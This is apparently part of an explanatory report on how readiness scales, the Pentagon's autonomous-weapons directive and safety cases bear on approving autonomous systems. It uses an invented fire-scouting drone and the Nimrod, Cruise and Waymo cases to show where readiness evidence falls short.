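The Pentagon uses TRLs mainly to decide whether a major programme may enter full development. A separate policy, Directive 3000.09, covers autonomous weapons, which it defines as those that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human intervention.

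The directive requires these weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise appropriate judgement over the use of force, and to be tested realistically against an enemy who adapts. Unless a weapon is exempt, senior officials must also review it before development and again before deployment, according to the US Department of Defense. *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, explains that the directive does not ban these weapons or require a "human in the loop", though many people think it does.

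The directive covers retraining more clearly than NASA's TRL definitions do. Its full text, in AGORA's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, requires a weapon to be retested if machine learning changes how it operates. This makes sense because a military AI system can reach TRL 7 and still fail on inputs unlike its training data, as *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty* warns.

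The senior review may be less of a barrier than it sounds. Human Rights Watch (2023) objects that officials can waive it "in cases of urgent military need". It also quotes a Pentagon spokesperson saying in 2019 that no weapon had yet been required to undergo it. Breaking Defense infers that either no proposed weapon had met the conditions for review or those that did had received waivers. In either case, an unused review is weak evidence of safety. Breaking Defense also notes that later official statements were more ambiguous.

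The definition also leaves out software that recommends targets to people. Officers who use Maven make the final choice, so Maven does not count as an autonomous weapon, even when they have to choose quickly. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the Pentagon should treat the whole chain of software and decisions leading to a strike as a weapon system. That would bring systems like Maven closer to requiring the review, but officials would have to decide where the chain begins.

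On 5 June 2026, a presidential memorandum ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year after that. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* argues for updating the existing definitions instead of replacing them.

The Pentagon's operational test office issued a manual on testing AI-enabled and autonomous systems in December 2024, after the directive, and a guidebook for tests during development followed in February 2025. Both treat testing as continuing after a system enters service, because its model, data and opponents can all change. Defence officials can therefore use a TRL to help decide whether to start full development, but not to answer the questions in the autonomy review.

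### A safety case for a scout drone

The following invented example shows where readiness evidence fits into a safety case. A fire service wants a drone to take off whenever a satellite detects a fire, fly to the site and send back pictures, without a person approving each flight.

| Part of the case | Content | Where TRL or ARL evidence enters |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Automatic scouting flights are acceptably safe over one named forest | Both scores must be for this use |
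| Operating limits | Daylight, light winds, below 120 metres, away from towns, and never while crewed aircraft are working on the fire | TRL: test conditions that match these limits |
| Hazard 1: the drone hits a crewed aircraft | An independent monitor blocks take-off when the airspace is closed or the radio link is down, and orders a landing if either happens in flight | TRL: tests of the monitor, including failed links |
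| Hazard 2: the drone falls on somebody | Motor failure rates, parachute tests and a count of people along the routes | TRL: life tests and flight records |
| Hazard 3: the drone sees no fire and the dispatcher recalls the crew | Results checked against fires that crews confirmed, and exercises with dispatchers | TRL: error rates; ARL: decisions in exercises and live use |
| Monitoring | Staff log near misses and missed fires, and stop all flights after any near miss with an aircraft | ARL: records of routine use, if they include outcomes |

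The argument must connect this evidence to the claim. For the first hazard, the engineers might argue that the monitor always receives a warning when a crewed aircraft is approaching, that it responds as if one were approaching when it receives no signal, and that a fault in the drone's main computer cannot disable it. A TRL of 8 supports these statements only if the tests covered them. A drone could reach TRL 8 through hundreds of flights with a perfect radio link, which would not show how the monitor responds when the signal is lost.

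The engineers may be unable to support a claim at all. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the drone misses fewer than 1 in 100 fires, they would need about 299 confirmed fires without a miss. If the forest has 40 fires a year, that would take more than seven years.

The engineers could instead narrow the claim with a rule that dispatchers may use the drone's pictures to send more help but never to cancel a crew. A missed fire then does much less harm, so the engineers can accept a higher miss rate. But they need to check that dispatchers don't start waiting for the pictures before sending anyone. They can do this in exercises and live trials, and the records would also count towards the ARL.

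### Arguments written to persuade

A developer writes a safety case to obtain permission to operate, so the case can easily turn into advocacy. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, has argued that people asked to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is and overlook evidence that it isn't.

The Royal Air Force's Nimrod is the best-known example. In 2006, one of these patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had recently completed a safety case for the fleet. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official inquiry, called it "a lamentable job from start to finish" in *The Nimrod Review* (2009). BAE Systems had left more than 40 per cent of the hazards open, and the outside adviser, QinetiQ, had endorsed the work without checking it properly.

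Haddon-Cave found that many of those involved had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown successfully for over 30 years, and had treated the safety case as paperwork. That long record made the fire seem unlikely, although the design had contained the hazard for decades. People can make the same mistake by assuming a system is safe because it has reached TRL 9.

Defenders of safety cases reply that these are faults in how people wrote and checked this one. One remedy is Assurance 2.0, a method by Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby that requires engineers to search for and record "defeaters", or reasons a claim might be false, and to answer each one. For the scout drone, a defeater might be that a crewed aircraft arrives before anyone has announced it. The method helps only if someone has the time and incentive to find awkward defeaters.

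Independent testing is a stronger remedy because it can produce evidence that the developer did not choose, such as the ACTIONS fire detector's failure on urban pictures. A reviewer who read only the developers' argument would probably have missed that failure.

Independence is expensive, though, and authorities often have fewer specialists than the companies they oversee. UL 4600 requires an independent assessment but does not require an outside body to certify the result. EASA's list of questions sensibly includes what expertise and access an authority needs, because a regulator without access to test data can verify little of what a developer claims. In May 2025, the US defence secretary cut the staff of the Pentagon's operational test office by about half, leaving fewer people to apply its new manual.

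A more basic objection is that little direct evidence shows that safety cases prevent accidents. Industries usually adopted them along with other reforms, so the effects of each are hard to separate. But fixed lists of tests can also fail, as they did before the loss of Ariane 501. A good safety case would have had to state why Ariane 4's software was suitable for Ariane 5's trajectory, which would at least have given reviewers a specific claim to challenge.

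### Losing permission

An authority gives permission based on the evidence it has at the time, and can suspend or restrict it when new evidence appears. In August 2023, California regulators allowed Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors, to charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any time of day. Cruise lost its permission in the state within months of this expansion.

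On 2 October, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car braked but ran over her before stopping. Its software wrongly classified the crash as a side impact and did not detect that she was underneath. The car then tried to pull over, as it was designed to do after a minor collision, and dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres), seriously injuring her.

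In this case, pulling over became the hazard, although it is a sensible way to keep a damaged car from blocking traffic. A safety case should therefore examine what each protective action does when the system has misunderstood the situation.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. It found that the cars were not safe for public operation and that the company had misrepresented safety information. The department said Cruise had not initially disclosed that the car had dragged the woman. Cruise disputed this, saying it had shown officials the full video.

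In November, Cruise recalled 950 cars to change their software. It estimated that, without the change, a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its driverless cars had covered just over 5 million miles, so even driving that distance without such a collision could not have ruled out the danger. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi business in December 2024.

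A TRL assessor could have given the cars the same score on 23 and 25 October, before and after the suspension, because they had carried passengers in real service and the suspension made no component less mature. The authority had changed its view of the risk and of the company's honesty, and no readiness scale measures whether a company tells regulators the truth.

The response was milder when Waymo cars passed stopped school buses. American drivers generally have to stop when a school bus has stopped with its red lights flashing. In October 2025, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal road safety regulator, opened an investigation after a video showed a Waymo car driving around a stopped bus in Atlanta. Austin's school district then reported that Waymo cars had illegally passed its buses 19 times since the start of the school year.

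Waymo updated its software in November and filed a recall covering 3,067 vehicles in December. Such a recall formally records a safety defect, but the cars can stay in service because the company can fix the defect by sending them new software. The district reported further violations after the update. In January 2026, the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents independently of the regulator, opened its own inquiry.

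Nobody had reported an injury from these incidents, and Waymo's overall injury record was much better than that of average drivers. Both facts count in Waymo's favour, but neither refutes the complaint. Children cross the road in front of stopped buses, and a competent and careful driver would have stopped. A fault that appears only at certain times and places can go unnoticed in an average over millions of miles.

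The fault also allowed for a narrower remedy than a suspension. The Austin school district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road while buses were picking up and dropping off children, until the company had fixed the problem. Waymo declined, and the district could not compel it to comply. A regulator with authority over the permit could have imposed that limit and let the service run for the rest of the day.
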